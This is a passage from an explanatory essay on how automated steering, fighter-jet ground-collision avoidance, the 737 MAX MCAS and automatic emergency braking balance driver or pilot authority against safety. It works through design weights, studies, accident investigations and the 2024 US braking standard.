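Thornton, Pan and colleagues (2017) develop this division between duties and consequences in *Incorporating Ethical Considerations Into Automated Vehicle Control*, and use the vehicle's role to guide the weights. Gerdes and Thornton give the examples of an automated taxi, which might put more weight on its passengers' comfort, as a good chauffeur would, and an automated ambulance, which might stay farther from pedestrians, in keeping with the medical duty to do no harm.

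The ambulance's role also does little to determine how it should drive. Its patient needs to reach hospital quickly, which is a reason to pass closer to other people, or at least to wait less often for a wide gap. Virtue ethics implies that both speed and caution matter to a good ambulance driver, but a designer cannot derive the controller's numerical settings from it.

### An obstacle and a double yellow line

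The Stanford group applied these ideas to a car on a two-lane road with an obstacle in its lane. Gerdes and Thornton ran simulations, and *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (Thornton, 2018) reports experiments with a real automated vehicle on a road with a double yellow line. The car drove itself, so the question was whether a traffic rule should stop it from continuing its journey.

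When the simulated car treated the lane boundaries as hard constraints, it stopped behind the obstacle. It obeyed the law but left its occupant stuck and made the blockage longer for the traffic behind. Gerdes and Thornton then replaced the boundary constraint with a penalty for crossing. With a low penalty in a passing zone, the car used the other lane to pass the obstacle, though the constraint against hitting other vehicles still prevented this if traffic was coming. Where oncoming traffic would be hard to see, they kept the penalty high and let the car use the shoulder.

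The size of the penalty also affects how the car passes. Sarah Thornton told New Atlas, a technology news site, that the car could cross the double line but pass as close as possible to the obstacle, which would be very uncomfortable for the passenger. It could also move further into the opposite lane to give the obstacle plenty of room.

To see why, suppose the car must cross the line by 0.5 metres just to clear the obstacle, and its passenger would like a gap of 1.5 metres. Passing carries a penalty of (1.5 − gap)² for discomfort, plus a weight *L* for each metre over the line, while stopping carries a penalty of 4.

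| Line weight *L* | Best gap (metres) | Cost of passing | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.39 | Passes with plenty of room |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3.00 | Passes close to the obstacle |
| 4 | 0 | 4.25 | Stops |

As the controller gives more weight to traffic law, the car first passes closer to the obstacle, and only at higher weights does it stop. Passing closer would be bad if the obstacle were a cyclist. A fixed penalty for crossing the line would work better, because once the car crossed, leaving less room would not reduce the penalty.

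Gerdes and Thornton think traffic laws generally belong among the costs because human drivers treat them that way. Drivers exceed speed limits slightly and cross double lines to pass parked vans, and a car that never did so might annoy people and hold up traffic. Gerdes later took a stricter position in a Stanford HAI article, where he rejects the argument that automated cars should speed because people do, and says that only the need to avoid a collision justifies breaking a traffic rule. On a strict reading, this would permit the car to cross the line to miss a bicycle but not to pass an obstacle it could safely stop behind. The passenger's autonomy over ends would then count for less than in the simulations.

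### Moral choices in the numbers

Critics of weights often say that the weights hide moral choices in what look like technical settings. *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) reports that critics of ethical planning algorithms complain that it is unclear how designers select principles and resolve conflicts between them.

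Even an engineer who knows the weights may misjudge the ranking, which strengthens the objection. In the wet-road example, suppose *V* is 100 and *W* is 500. With one second left, the controller exceeds the stability limit to avoid the obstacle. With half a second left, it stays within the limit and hits the obstacle, although nobody decided that stability should matter more then. Extra steering now has less time to move the car sideways, so each unit of it prevents less of the overlap.

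A very large obstacle weight would make the ranking consistent, but Gerdes and Thornton warn that cost terms of very different sizes can cause rapidly changing or extreme steering. They give this as a reason to use constraints, but slack variables bring the large weights back when the constraints conflict. It would be more reliable to first find the plans with the least collision and then choose the most stable of them.

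The engineers reply that explicit weights make moral choices easier to discuss. Gerdes and Thornton hope that programmers, regulators and road users will debate the priorities openly. Suryana and colleagues go further and score a planned path by how well it serves the reasons of different people. With one reason for each person, their score is

*S* = *B* × (*w*₁*F*₁ + *w*₂*F*₂ + *w*₃*F*₃).

Each *F* is one person's satisfaction with the path, averaged over time, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each *w* is that person's weight, and *B* is a balance factor that falls as the weights become less equal and reaches zero if any weight is zero.

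One test of the score uses a car stuck behind a cyclist at 5 km/h, on a road where overtaking is illegal. A policymaker wants the car to keep to its lane, the driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants space and doesn't want a car behind her for long. The car can overtake with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind. With equal weights, overtaking with the small gap scores highest and staying behind scores lowest. Small changes in the weights can switch the choice abruptly.

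The result depends as much on the satisfaction curves as on the weights. Under the published formulas, a car two metres over the line scores 0.67 for obeying the law, while a driver who has waited ten seconds longer than his patience allows scores 0.14. Averaging over time also reduces the effect of brief dangers on the score. If the car comes 1.5 metres too close to the cyclist for one second of a ten-second manoeuvre, her average score for safe distance falls by only about 0.03. A regulator who examined only the weights would miss the effects of the curves and the averaging.

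The balance factor does not protect anyone in the way Suryana and colleagues intend. It depends on the weights and not on the path, so it multiplies every path's score by the same amount. Unless it is zero, the same path wins with or without it. (It is also lower than they report for weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. They give 0.487, but their formula gives about 0.40.)

Still, these mistakes are visible because the formulas are public. Suryana and colleagues also suggest that a regulator could infer from a car's choices which weights might have produced them, without seeing the manufacturer's code. Many combinations of weights lead to the same choice, so the regulator would get only a range, but that could be enough to show that a manufacturer had given cyclists too little weight.

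### Sharing the wheel and taking turns

The alternative to Stanford's shared control is traded control, in which the driver and the system take turns driving. Gerdes and Thornton write that every automated test vehicle they know of has a "big red button" that returns control to the human. They ask whether a car should hand over control when it predicts a collision, since a person who has been doing something else may not understand the situation in time. They leave the question open and note that aircraft makers have also disagreed about who should have final authority.

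Meaningful human control is one standard for judging such arrangements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out its two conditions in 2018. The system's behaviour must respond to the reasons of the relevant people (tracking), and it must be possible to trace responsibility for that behaviour to at least one person (tracing). Suryana and colleagues' scores are meant to measure tracking.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared shared and traded control in a driving simulator. The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, came from Delft University of Technology's student and research community. They wore virtual reality headsets and held a force-feedback steering wheel. The car kept to 50 km/h on a two-way rural road, where participants repeatedly had to overtake slower traffic by moving into the oncoming lane.

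Each person did one run without automation, four with shared control and four with traded control. In every automated run, the system followed a recorded path towards a motorcyclist and gave no warning, so the driver had to prevent the crash. Under shared control, the driver and the system both applied force to the wheel throughout. Under traded control, the system stopped steering when the driver's turning force exceeded 0.2 newton metres, and gradually resumed after the force had stayed below that level for more than a second.

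George and colleagues predicted eight differences in behaviour and found four. With shared control, drivers reacted about 1.3 standard deviations sooner, used less maximum force, kept a longer time to collision with the motorcyclist, and intervened more often. The researchers detected no difference between the two modes in how much the driver and system pushed against each other, how often drivers reversed their steering, how smooth the path was, or how far it departed from the recorded path.

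Part of the difference may come from how George and colleagues measured each mode. They counted an intervention in the traded mode when the driver pushed hard enough to switch the automation off, but in the shared mode they counted one each time the driver and system began to oppose each other, which would tend to raise the number. They used similar definitions to measure reaction time. The longer time to collision is better evidence for shared control, because they calculated it the same way for both modes.

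Drivers' behaviour was a poor guide to how much control they felt they had. George and colleagues predicted fifteen links between behaviour and ratings but confirmed only one, that people felt less understood by the car when they and the system pushed against each other more. Contrary to prediction, drivers who reacted later reported more control. Participants also rated shared control higher than the other mode for control, cooperation, safety and trust, but these comparisons were exploratory. George and colleagues call their findings preliminary and note that neither mode was a state-of-the-art version.

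The study also tested the opposite of the situation for which Stanford built its controller: the driver was right and the automation was wrong, so a system that gave way easily was safer. If only the automation has detected an obstacle, that same system may let the driver hit it. George and colleagues recommend studying such cases next, including emergency braking. Their results support using shared control to keep drivers alert to the system's mistakes, but they do not show that it corrects drivers' mistakes any better.

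### Responsibility for a blended command

When two commands combine, it can be hard to say who caused the result. Wu, Zhao and Yu (2025), in *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors*, give a simple version of the problem. Their system helps a driver adjust her speed before she changes lanes, and adds its own acceleration to hers:

*u* = *u*(human) + *u*(automation).

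The system can make the car do the opposite of what the driver asks even when her input counts in full. If she accelerates at 1 m/s² and the system adds −3 m/s², the car slows at 2 m/s². The fact that her input always counts is therefore not enough to support the claim that she keeps authority.

Wu and colleagues limit this with a "minimal intervention" controller, which penalises the system's effort. To allow for uncertainty about the driver, it models her as switching at random between finding the task easy and finding it difficult, and estimates her current state from imperfect observations. In simulations based on recorded traffic, their stronger controller reduced speed disturbances and shortened lane changes. The minimal version used less automated effort and was more comfortable, but lost some of that stability and efficiency. Compared with vehicles using SAE Level 2 automation, the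 minimal version allowed earlier lane changes with slightly less stability.

Using the least steering effort does not always interfere least with the driver. A gentle push that makes her miss the gap she was aiming for may disrupt her plan more than a hard push that helps her complete it. The Stanford controller has the same weakness, because it measures the change to her steering without accounting for her reasons for steering that way.

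Engineers can partly answer the worry about responsibility by recording both the driver's steering command and the controller's. After a crash, an investigator could then calculate where the driver's steering alone would have taken the car. Investigators have no comparable record of a human driver's intentions. But the driver was also reacting to the system, so she might have steered differently without it.

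George and colleagues worry that drivers will accept responsibility even when a system's limits leave them unable to exercise it. Participants in the Delft simulator reported feeling highly responsible under both modes, after the researchers had told them that they must intervene when the automation behaved unsafely. A warning in the owner's manual may therefore make a driver feel responsible for a steering command that she could not have stopped. The tracing condition would be easier to meet if the manufacturer were responsible for the part of the command that its controller added.

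### Drivers who fight the wheel

A driver who feels an unexpected force on the wheel may resist it by reflex, even when it would steer her away from danger. Several of the Delft participants complained of forces that worked against their intentions, and one felt less responsible after the shared system seemed to force a manoeuvre. Subtle forces in the direction they already wanted to go made them feel they were working with the car.

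With steer-by-wire, the driver's hands have no mechanical connection to the road wheels, so she cannot reflexively force them back and defeat a good intervention. But when the controller turns the road wheels without her, the force she feels at the steering wheel may stop matching what she is doing. Obstacle avoidance usually needs large steering changes, and *The virtual wheel concept* notes that steering feel depends heavily on the forces on the tyres. Balachandran and colleagues propose predictive feedback, in which the steering wheel applies a force based on the controller's plan. The driver can then begin to steer round the obstacle herself, leaving the controller less to change.

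Good feedback cannot help when the sensors detect an obstacle that does not exist. A driver in a conventional car could hold the wheel straight against a false activation, but in a steer-by-wire car she can do so only if the designers have included an override. In the formula, a large enough obstacle weight always overrides her command. Designers could lower that weight when she steers firmly against the correction and the detection is uncertain. But a driver who panics may steer just as firmly, so they would still have to decide how certain a detection must be before the controller overrides her.

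## Two aircraft systems that override the pilot

The Stanford controller gives each of its aims a weight. The engineers behind the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which pulls F-16 and F-35 fighter jets out of dives, ranked their aims instead and put avoiding a crash last. Auto GCAS has saved at least a dozen pilots. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX airliner also moved the controls without the pilots' command, and it helped cause two crashes that killed 346 people.

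### Why avoiding the crash comes last

Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*, a US Air Force account, lists the three requirements for Auto GCAS in order of priority: "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions". The first means the system must not make the aircraft lose controlled flight, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger. The second means it must stay in the background while the pilot flies low, attacks ground targets or keeps close formation.

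FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the web page of an open-source version for small aircraft, explains why a system whose only purpose is to prevent collisions uses this order. A pull-up based on a wrong reading of the aircraft's attitude (which way up it is and where its nose points) could fly a healthy aircraft into the ground, so the system switches itself off if it cannot verify that reading. Non-interference comes second because pilots turn off systems that keep interrupting them, and a needless pull-up can distract or disorient a pilot.

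Experience with older systems, which only warned the pilot, supports the second point. Amy Burns, a programme manager at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed after the Air Force added these systems. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues, 2011), the developers' paper, likewise prioritises preventing nuisance warnings over recovering the aircraft.

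So the engineers expected a system that interfered less to save more lives, because pilots would switch it off less. They did not conclude that an undisturbed flight matters more than a pilot's life. Suppose one version prevents 98% of crashes when it is on, but pilots switch it off for 30% of their flying. It prevents about 69% of crashes overall. A version that interferes less and prevents only 90% when it is on, but is switched off for 2% of flying, prevents about 88% overall.

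### The last moment at which a recovery still works

Auto GCAS continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at that moment, and compares it with a stored map of terrain heights. While the predicted path clears the ground by a set margin, the system leaves control with the pilot. When the path is about to fall within that margin, the system prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, climbs at 5 G (five times gravity) and then hands control back.

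Altunkaya and Ozkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design*, express the ideal timing as an equation:

min [*h*(*t*) − *e*(*t*)] = *b*,

where *h* is the aircraft's height during the recovery, *e* is the height of the ground beneath it and *b* is the margin. The lowest point of the recovery should just touch the margin. If the aircraft clears the ground by more than *b*, the system acted too early. They also require the recovery to use at least one control to its permitted maximum.

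A harsher recovery leaves the pilot in command for longer. Suppose a jet is diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres a second, so it loses 125 metres of height each second. It needs one second to roll upright and must keep a 50-metre margin. Pulling up at 5 G uses about 213 metres of height, so the system can wait until the jet is about 390 metres above flat ground. Pulling up at 2 G uses about 854 metres, so the system must begin at about 1,030 metres, roughly five seconds sooner. These figures assume constant speed and constant net upward acceleration.

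Small aircraft can't pull up as hard, but they fly slowly enough to turn away. Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, studied a system that tracks three escapes: a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn. It takes control only when just one escape remains and is about to become impossible, and then flies it. In simulations of more than 60,000 conditions, it protected the aircraft 98.45% of the time.

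Choosing the last available escape gives the pilot the most time but leaves no alternative if the prediction is wrong. The left turn worked 96.6% of the time and the right turn 98.8%. A system that chooses by timing alone can pass up a right turn and then make the less reliable left turn a second later.

The system also needs accurate position, altitude and airspeed data. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) recommends that a civil version go into standby whenever any of these data become too inaccurate for it to work properly. This prevents some false activations, but it also means the system can fail to activate when it should.

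### Waiting as a way to respect autonomy

A low pass, an attack run and a dive by an unconscious pilot can look alike until the aircraft is close to the ground. A system that waits until the last safe moment to take over does not have to tell them apart before then. A pilot who means to pull out will normally do so by that point, and hardly any pilot plans to hit the ground. If the dive continues, the pilot has probably not noticed the danger or cannot respond. Hooker and Kim's test depends on what a person had decided to do, and waiting provides most of the evidence about that decision.

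Airman Magazine describes a student F-16 pilot who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 G. His jet fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet while his instructor called for him to recover. The student had less than four seconds to live when the system rolled the jet upright and pulled it out of the dive. This is the easiest kind of soft paternalism to defend, because the student was exercising no control autonomy for the system to violate and the recovery served almost any purpose he could have had.

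The inference from the delay is weaker for a skilled pilot who intends to pull out harder than the system would, because that pilot can safely wait longer than the system. Altunkaya and Ozkol point out that pilots may regard a gentle recovery as unnecessary because they could have managed a sharper one later. This is a reason to match the automatic manoeuvre to what pilots do, and another reason to let pilots override the system, as Defence Blog reports they can with Auto GCAS.

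As with Narayanan's controller, handing control back is a problem because the pilot may still be unconscious once the aircraft is safe. Altunkaya and Ozkol cite research that puts the whole period of incapacitation after such a blackout at 28 seconds, far longer than the pull-up. LeClair and colleagues list several ways to end an intervention in a small aircraft. In one, the autopilot stays on until the pilot disconnects it. This seems the best choice if the pilot might be incapacitated, since an alert pilot loses little by having to press a button.

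### The record since 2014

Engineers had a working version in the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme. In 2003 Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician, reviewed the accident data behind that decision and found that they left out flying hours, which are needed to calculate accident rates. After adding them, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too late or were incapacitated, rather than because of combat or mechanical failure. In tests that ended in 2010, the system performed 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure.

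The Air Force put the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System into service on the F-16 in autumn 2014. Airman Magazine counted four saves by May 2016, and Altunkaya and Ozkol report eight pilots and seven aircraft saved by 2019. The highest official count is 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, from AFRL's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. In 2016 the Air Force forecast that the system would save 10 lives and at least 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining service. The F-35 received the system in 2019, and the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes continuing upgrades to the F-16 version.

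These numbers are plausible. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) reports that F-16s had 34 accidents between 1992 and 2004 in which a controllable aircraft hit the ground, killing 24 people. But AFRL's page lists only saves. It doesn't report flying hours, needless pull-ups or crashes of aircraft that had the system, so its figures have the same gap that Mapes found in the older data.

AFRL states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths of this kind. FAA VAIL Project claims that no F-16 had such an accident in the eight years after installation, but it offers no supporting accident data. Such a system is also not built to prevent every crash. For example, LeClair and colleagues describe an interlock that disables it while the landing gear is down.

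There is less evidence about pilots' trust than about saves. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, notes that pilots insist on having final authority. Hook and colleagues cite research in which frequent false alarms soon led pilots to ignore the older warning systems or switch them off. Both findings fit the engineers' ranking, though neither measures how far F-16 pilots trust Auto GCAS.

### Setting limits for small aircraft

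No automatic version is yet available for general aviation, which is mostly small private aircraft. Hook and colleagues report an estimate that such a system could prevent up to 26% of fatal accidents in general aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored both their study and the proposals of LeClair and colleagues, which are not FAA policy.

Aviation engineers use "nuisance" for any needless activation by a system that is working as designed, whether or not there was a real hazard. An "erroneous" activation comes from a fault, such as a mistake in the terrain map. LeClair and colleagues adapt their limits from the rules for systems that keep airliners apart.

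| What goes wrong | Proposed limit per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Nuisance activation | 1 in 1,000 when cruising at least 1,000 feet above mountainous terrain; up to 1 in 10 in continuous low flight |
| The system tries to avoid the ground and fails | 1 in 1,000 |
| An erroneous activation creates a risk of collision | 1 in 100,000 en route; 1 in 10,000 near airports |

Doing no harm clearly still ranks first, with a limit 10 to 100 times stricter than the limit on failing to avoid the ground. The limits on interference and on failing to avoid the ground are equally strict in cruise, but in low flight the limit on interference is looser. The military ranking therefore only partly carries over to civil aircraft.

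LeClair and colleagues also use a risk ratio, which is the risk of collision with the system divided by the risk without it. A ratio below one means the system reduces the risk. Suppose there would be 100 crashes without a system. System A prevents 98 of them but causes 10 new ones, for a ratio of 0.12. System B prevents 80 and causes none, for a ratio of 0.20. A has the better ratio, but B would be chosen under a rule that puts doing no harm first. LeClair and colleagues lean towards that rule when they call creating a danger "a completely different situation philosophically" from failing to remove one.

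The proposal's limit on creating danger is less strict than it looks. US general aviation had 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours in fiscal year 2019, and 26% of that is about 0.26. The en route limit allows one erroneous activation with a risk of collision per 100,000 hours. At that limit, the system would do more harm than good if over a quarter of these activations ended in a fatal crash. At the limit for flying near airports, it would do so if more than about one in 40 did. The proposal's safety therefore depends heavily on pilots recognising a fault and disconnecting the system.

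For performance, LeClair and colleagues want the system to fail less often than an average pilot would from the same point. Their worked example compares the two failure rates, although their summary compares the system's chance of success with the pilot's chance of crashing, a test that a very poor system could pass. In the example, one flight in 1,000 would hit the ground from the chosen point. A system that took control there would intervene needlessly 999 times out of 1,000, so a system that has to avoid interference must wait much longer.

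The tests do not yet show that a small aircraft can meet these limits. LeClair and colleagues report few nuisance activations in 61.3 hours of test flights with an early version of NASA's software. Even if there had been none, 61.3 hours would be too few to rule out a rate of one every 20 hours. Hook and colleagues ran another version on records of 8,241 flight segments by Cessna 172 light aircraft near Los Angeles. It would have taken control unnecessarily in 34% of the segments. In total, it would have activated 6,757 times in 3,377 hours, or about twice an hour.

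Most of these activations came near runways, often while pilots practised landing and taking off again. Some came from errors in the recorded positions, and a few were justified. In the March records, suppressing activations over mapped runways raised the share of flights without an activation from 40% to 66%. Hook and colleagues suggest suppressing activations within a set distance of an airstrip instead, but a larger zone would also remove protection from a pilot who was about to hit the ground there.

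### MCAS and its single sensor

Boeing built MCAS to change how the 737 MAX handles. The aircraft's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and are mounted further forward. When the nose is high relative to the oncoming air, the engines add lift that makes the control column feel too light as the wing approaches a stall. MCAS countered this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It activated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted.

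In the original design, MCAS relied on one sensor for the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, although the aircraft had two. If the reading was high, MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds. Pilots could interrupt this with the electric trim switches on the control wheel. If the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS could start again. Pulling back on the column did not stop MCAS, although it would have stopped automatic nose-down trim on earlier 737s. To stop MCAS completely, the crew had to use two cutout switches, which also disabled the electric trim.

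Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. According to the 2019 final report by Indonesia's accident investigators, a recently fitted sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the captain kept trimming it back up. He then handed control to the first officer, who did not correct the trim enough. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault, used the cutout switches and landed safely, but they left important details out of the maintenance log.

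Repetition made a single wrong reading much more dangerous. If a crew has a 99% chance of correcting each push, and the attempts are independent, its chance of correcting 20 in a row is about 82%. In reality, tired and distracted pilots probably get worse at correcting the pushes as they continue.

Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and their training. The Indonesian investigators listed this among the causes, along with MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, two steps below "catastrophic", because it expected pilots to recognise it and respond within seconds. But the crew also faced a stall warning and conflicting airspeed readings, and the message meant to tell them that the two sensors disagreed did not work on their aircraft.

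After that crash, Boeing told airlines about the fault and the cutout switches. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed soon after take-off and read about 75 degrees, while the right one read about 15. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the crew used the cutout switches. By then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual trim wheel. Flight data indicate that they restored the electric trim and that MCAS then activated again. All 157 people on board died.

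In their 2022 final report, Ethiopia's investigators named the repeated nose-down commands from MCAS as the most probable cause. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed about MCAS, but objected that the report should also have included the crew's handling of trim and engine thrust. This objection does little to excuse the design, because a system that depends on a quick and correct human response has to allow for pilots who are startled and overloaded.

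The FAA allowed the 737 MAX to return to service in November 2020 with a redesigned MCAS. It now compares both sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once per event, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column alone. The sensor-disagreement message became standard, and pilots must train on MCAS in a simulator. In both accidents the sensors differed by far more than 5.5 degrees, so the new version would have left control with the crew.

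### Evidence, authority and disclosure

| | Auto GCAS | MCAS before the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence required | The predicted recovery path meets the margin above mapped terrain | One sensor gives a high reading |
| Authority | A roll to upright and a 5 G climb | Up to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement, repeatedly |
| If the data are doubtful | Stands by | Acts anyway |
| Pilot override | A single override function | Trim switches interrupt it, cutout switches stop it |
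| Disclosure | Prompts the pilot before it acts | No mention in the manual, no signal that it was active |

How forcefully a system takes control is a poor measure of how much it threatens a pilot's autonomy. Auto GCAS takes more drastic control than MCAS did, but its 5 G climb lasts seconds and ends once the danger has passed. A false reading could keep MCAS moving the controls against the crew's inputs for the rest of the flight.

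MCAS also offered far less benefit, because airliners in ordinary service rarely come close to a stall. In terms of the inequality for the stopped car, the chance *m* that the intervention was needed was tiny, while the harm *S* from a needless one could include the deaths of everybody on board. Even rare false activations therefore outweighed the benefit of MCAS on a normal flight.

Keeping MCAS out of the manual weakened the pilots' ability to override it, because a cutout switch is of little use to someone who does not know that a system is moving the stabiliser. For a civil Auto GCAS, LeClair and colleagues want a visual alert just before the system acts and distinct visual and spoken warnings while it does. If the ground is still a threat after the pilot disconnects the system, the warnings should continue, so that the pilot knows that he has control and why the system took it.

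LeClair and colleagues take a broader lesson from the 737 MAX, that designers must count the collisions a system might cause as well as those it would prevent. They propose that a separate autopilot limit Auto GCAS's commands, so that a faulty command could produce only a normal rate of turn or climb. Yet they begin with the same "major" rating that Boeing gave MCAS, raising it to "hazardous" where a fault could lead to a collision, most likely in cloud, at night or at low altitude. They also require emergency procedures, but the rating still depends on a surprised pilot quickly working out which of two systems to trust.

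### Would the ranking suit a car?

In a strict ranking, a lower aim counts only when the options are equal on every higher one. This would stop Auto GCAS from ever acting, because every pull-up carries some risk of causing harm, while the system causes no harm by standing by. In practice, the higher aims work as thresholds. Once the risk of causing harm and the rate of needless activations are low enough, the system may do whatever best prevents a crash.

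Thresholds still prevent some rescues. Imagine 1,000 crash alarms based on doubtful data, and suppose that a needless pull-up causes a crash 2% of the time while a needed one always works. If only 10 of the alarms are real, standing by loses 10 aircraft and pulling up every time loses about 20. If 100 are real, standing by loses 100 and pulling up loses 18. Always standing by on doubtful data can therefore be defended for a fighter if enough of these alarms are false, which is an empirical question.

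The case for putting non-interference above collision avoidance is weaker on a road. The pilot benefits from being left alone, but is also the person most likely to die if Auto GCAS activates too late. If a car intervenes too late, the driver has kept control, but a pedestrian may be injured or killed. Mill's harm principle does not entitle the driver to put others at risk in this way. The practical argument still applies, since drivers also switch off annoying systems, but designers could respond with better sensors or a system that drivers cannot easily disable, instead of accepting more missed activations.

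Doing no harm is also harder to put first in traffic. An F-16 usually recovers into empty sky, but a car that brakes for a pedestrian may injure someone in the vehicle behind. If doing no harm strictly came first, the car could not brake, even if the pedestrian would otherwise certainly die. The NASA software that Hook and colleagues tested has a more suitable order within its wider control framework, which puts human safety first, then avoiding damage to property, then completing the mission. This order would put a pedestrian's life above damage to the car and the driver's journey, but it would not settle how to weigh the pedestrian against the person behind.

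The last safe moment is also less certain on a road than in the air, because pedestrians can move unpredictably while mountains stay in their mapped positions. If a pedestrian is walking at 1.5 metres a second, whether she stops or carries on changes her position one second later by most of a car's width. A system that waits until a collision is certain may have no room left to brake. In 2018 an Uber test car whose software suppressed braking to avoid false alarms hit and killed a pedestrian. Late activation is easier to defend when a driver alone in her car is heading for a wall, because the wall will not move and a late decision would hurt only her.

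## Emergency braking and the 2018 Uber crash

Most new cars now have automatic emergency braking (AEB), which must time its braking around moving vehicles and pedestrians. It has to brake early enough to protect people outside the car, but not so early that it constantly overrides drivers who were about to brake.

### How the system chooses its moment

The basic measure is time to collision, which is the distance to the obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. The driver 26 metres behind the stopped car is closing at 13.9 metres a second, so her time to collision is about 1.9 seconds. A car travelling at speed *v* and braking at *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop, so it must start braking when the time to collision is *v*/2*a*. For her that is 0.87 seconds, and at 100 km/h it would be 1.74 seconds. A system that used one threshold for all speeds would therefore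 brake too early in town or too late on a motorway.

An emergency braking system normally warns the driver before it brakes. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US accident investigators' report on the Uber crash, describes how a Volvo XC90 alerts the driver, then brakes for her if she does not brake or steer away. Some other systems brake partially first, which gets the driver's attention and does less damage if the alarm is false. In many cars, the driver can override the braking by turning the wheel sharply or pushing firmly on the accelerator.

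Waiting for the driver costs nothing until the last moment at which the car could still stop. After that, a delay of *t* seconds means an impact speed of

√(2 × *a* × *v* × *t*).

For the driver behind the stopped car, with braking at 8 metres per second squared, the results are:

| Delay after the last moment (seconds) | Impact speed (km/h) |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car just stops in time |
| 0.1 | 17 |
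| 0.25 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 38 |

The first tenth of a second of delay in braking does a disproportionate amount of damage. A designer who is unsure of the road's grip or the obstacle's exact position therefore has good reason to make the vehicle brake slightly early, even though this causes more nuisance activations.

It is harder to decide when the system should brake because a driver can sometimes swerve around an obstacle when it is too late to stop. At 80 km/h, a car needs 31 metres to stop, but under the earlier assumptions about steering, a driver could still get round a stopped car from 18 metres. A system that waited until she could no longer swerve would leave her in control for almost 0.6 seconds longer than one that braked at 31 metres. If she did nothing in that time, the car would hit the obstacle at about 51 km/h, even with the system braking.

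### The American standard

In May 2024, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which requires automatic emergency braking (AEB) on new light vehicles. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), published in the Federal Register, requires the system to work at 10 to 145 km/h for a vehicle ahead and at 10 to 73 km/h for a pedestrian. In track tests at up to 100 km/h, it must avoid any contact with the test vehicle or dummy.

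This requirement limits how long a carmaker can let the car wait for the driver to act. At 80 km/h, a car can avoid a stopped vehicle by braking alone only if it starts braking while a driver could still swerve. The standard therefore gives preventing the collision priority over leaving the driver in control for about another half second.

The standard also includes two tests for false activation. The car must not brake hard when it drives over a steel plate in the road or when it passes between two parked cars. These tests are sensible but cover only a small part of what can mislead a sensor. *NHTSA*, a report in the trucking magazine Land Line, mentions false activations that truckers attributed to the shadow of an overpass and to guardrails on a bend.

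Carmakers may not fit a switch whose only purpose is to turn AEB off, except on police vehicles. They may fit a control, such as a towing mode, that turns it off as a side effect. Mill's harm principle supports the ban, because a driver who switched AEB off permanently would be imposing a risk on everyone in front of her. The ban is compatible with letting her cancel a single intervention she can see is mistaken.

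NHTSA predicted that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year, according to the National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. The carmakers' association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, says the standard will "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers" and do little for safety. In January 2025 it asked a federal appeals court to review the standard, and the court put the case on hold the following month while the Trump administration reconsidered the rule.

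On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for large carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031, and for small ones from 2030 to 2032. The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA makes the change final, although FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* presents the extension as already decided. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology had not progressed as much as the agency expected. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that 2025 models had trouble at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. In 2024 the head of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety said its research had found that pedestrian systems performed poorly in the dark (Carrier Management, 2024).

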